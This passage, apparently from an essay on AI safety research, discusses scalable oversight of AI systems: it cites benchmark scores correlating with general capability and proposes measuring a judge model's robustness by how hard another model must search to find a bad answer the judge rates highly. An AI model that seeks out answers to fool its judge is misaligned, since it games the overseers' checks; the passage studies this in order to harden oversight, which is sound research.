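Improving the judge may also have the largest capability externality after coding, since a better judge can help train a model to do almost anything better. Ren and colleagues found a similar overlap in research on supervising AI systems that surpass their supervisors. Scores on two benchmarks commonly used in that research, GPQA and QuALITY, had correlations of 77.7% and 88.8% with capability, so a method that raises them may just be a better way to answer questions. To target robustness, a team could hold the judge's average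 accuracy fixed and measure how much harder another model has to search to find a bad answer that the judge rates highly.
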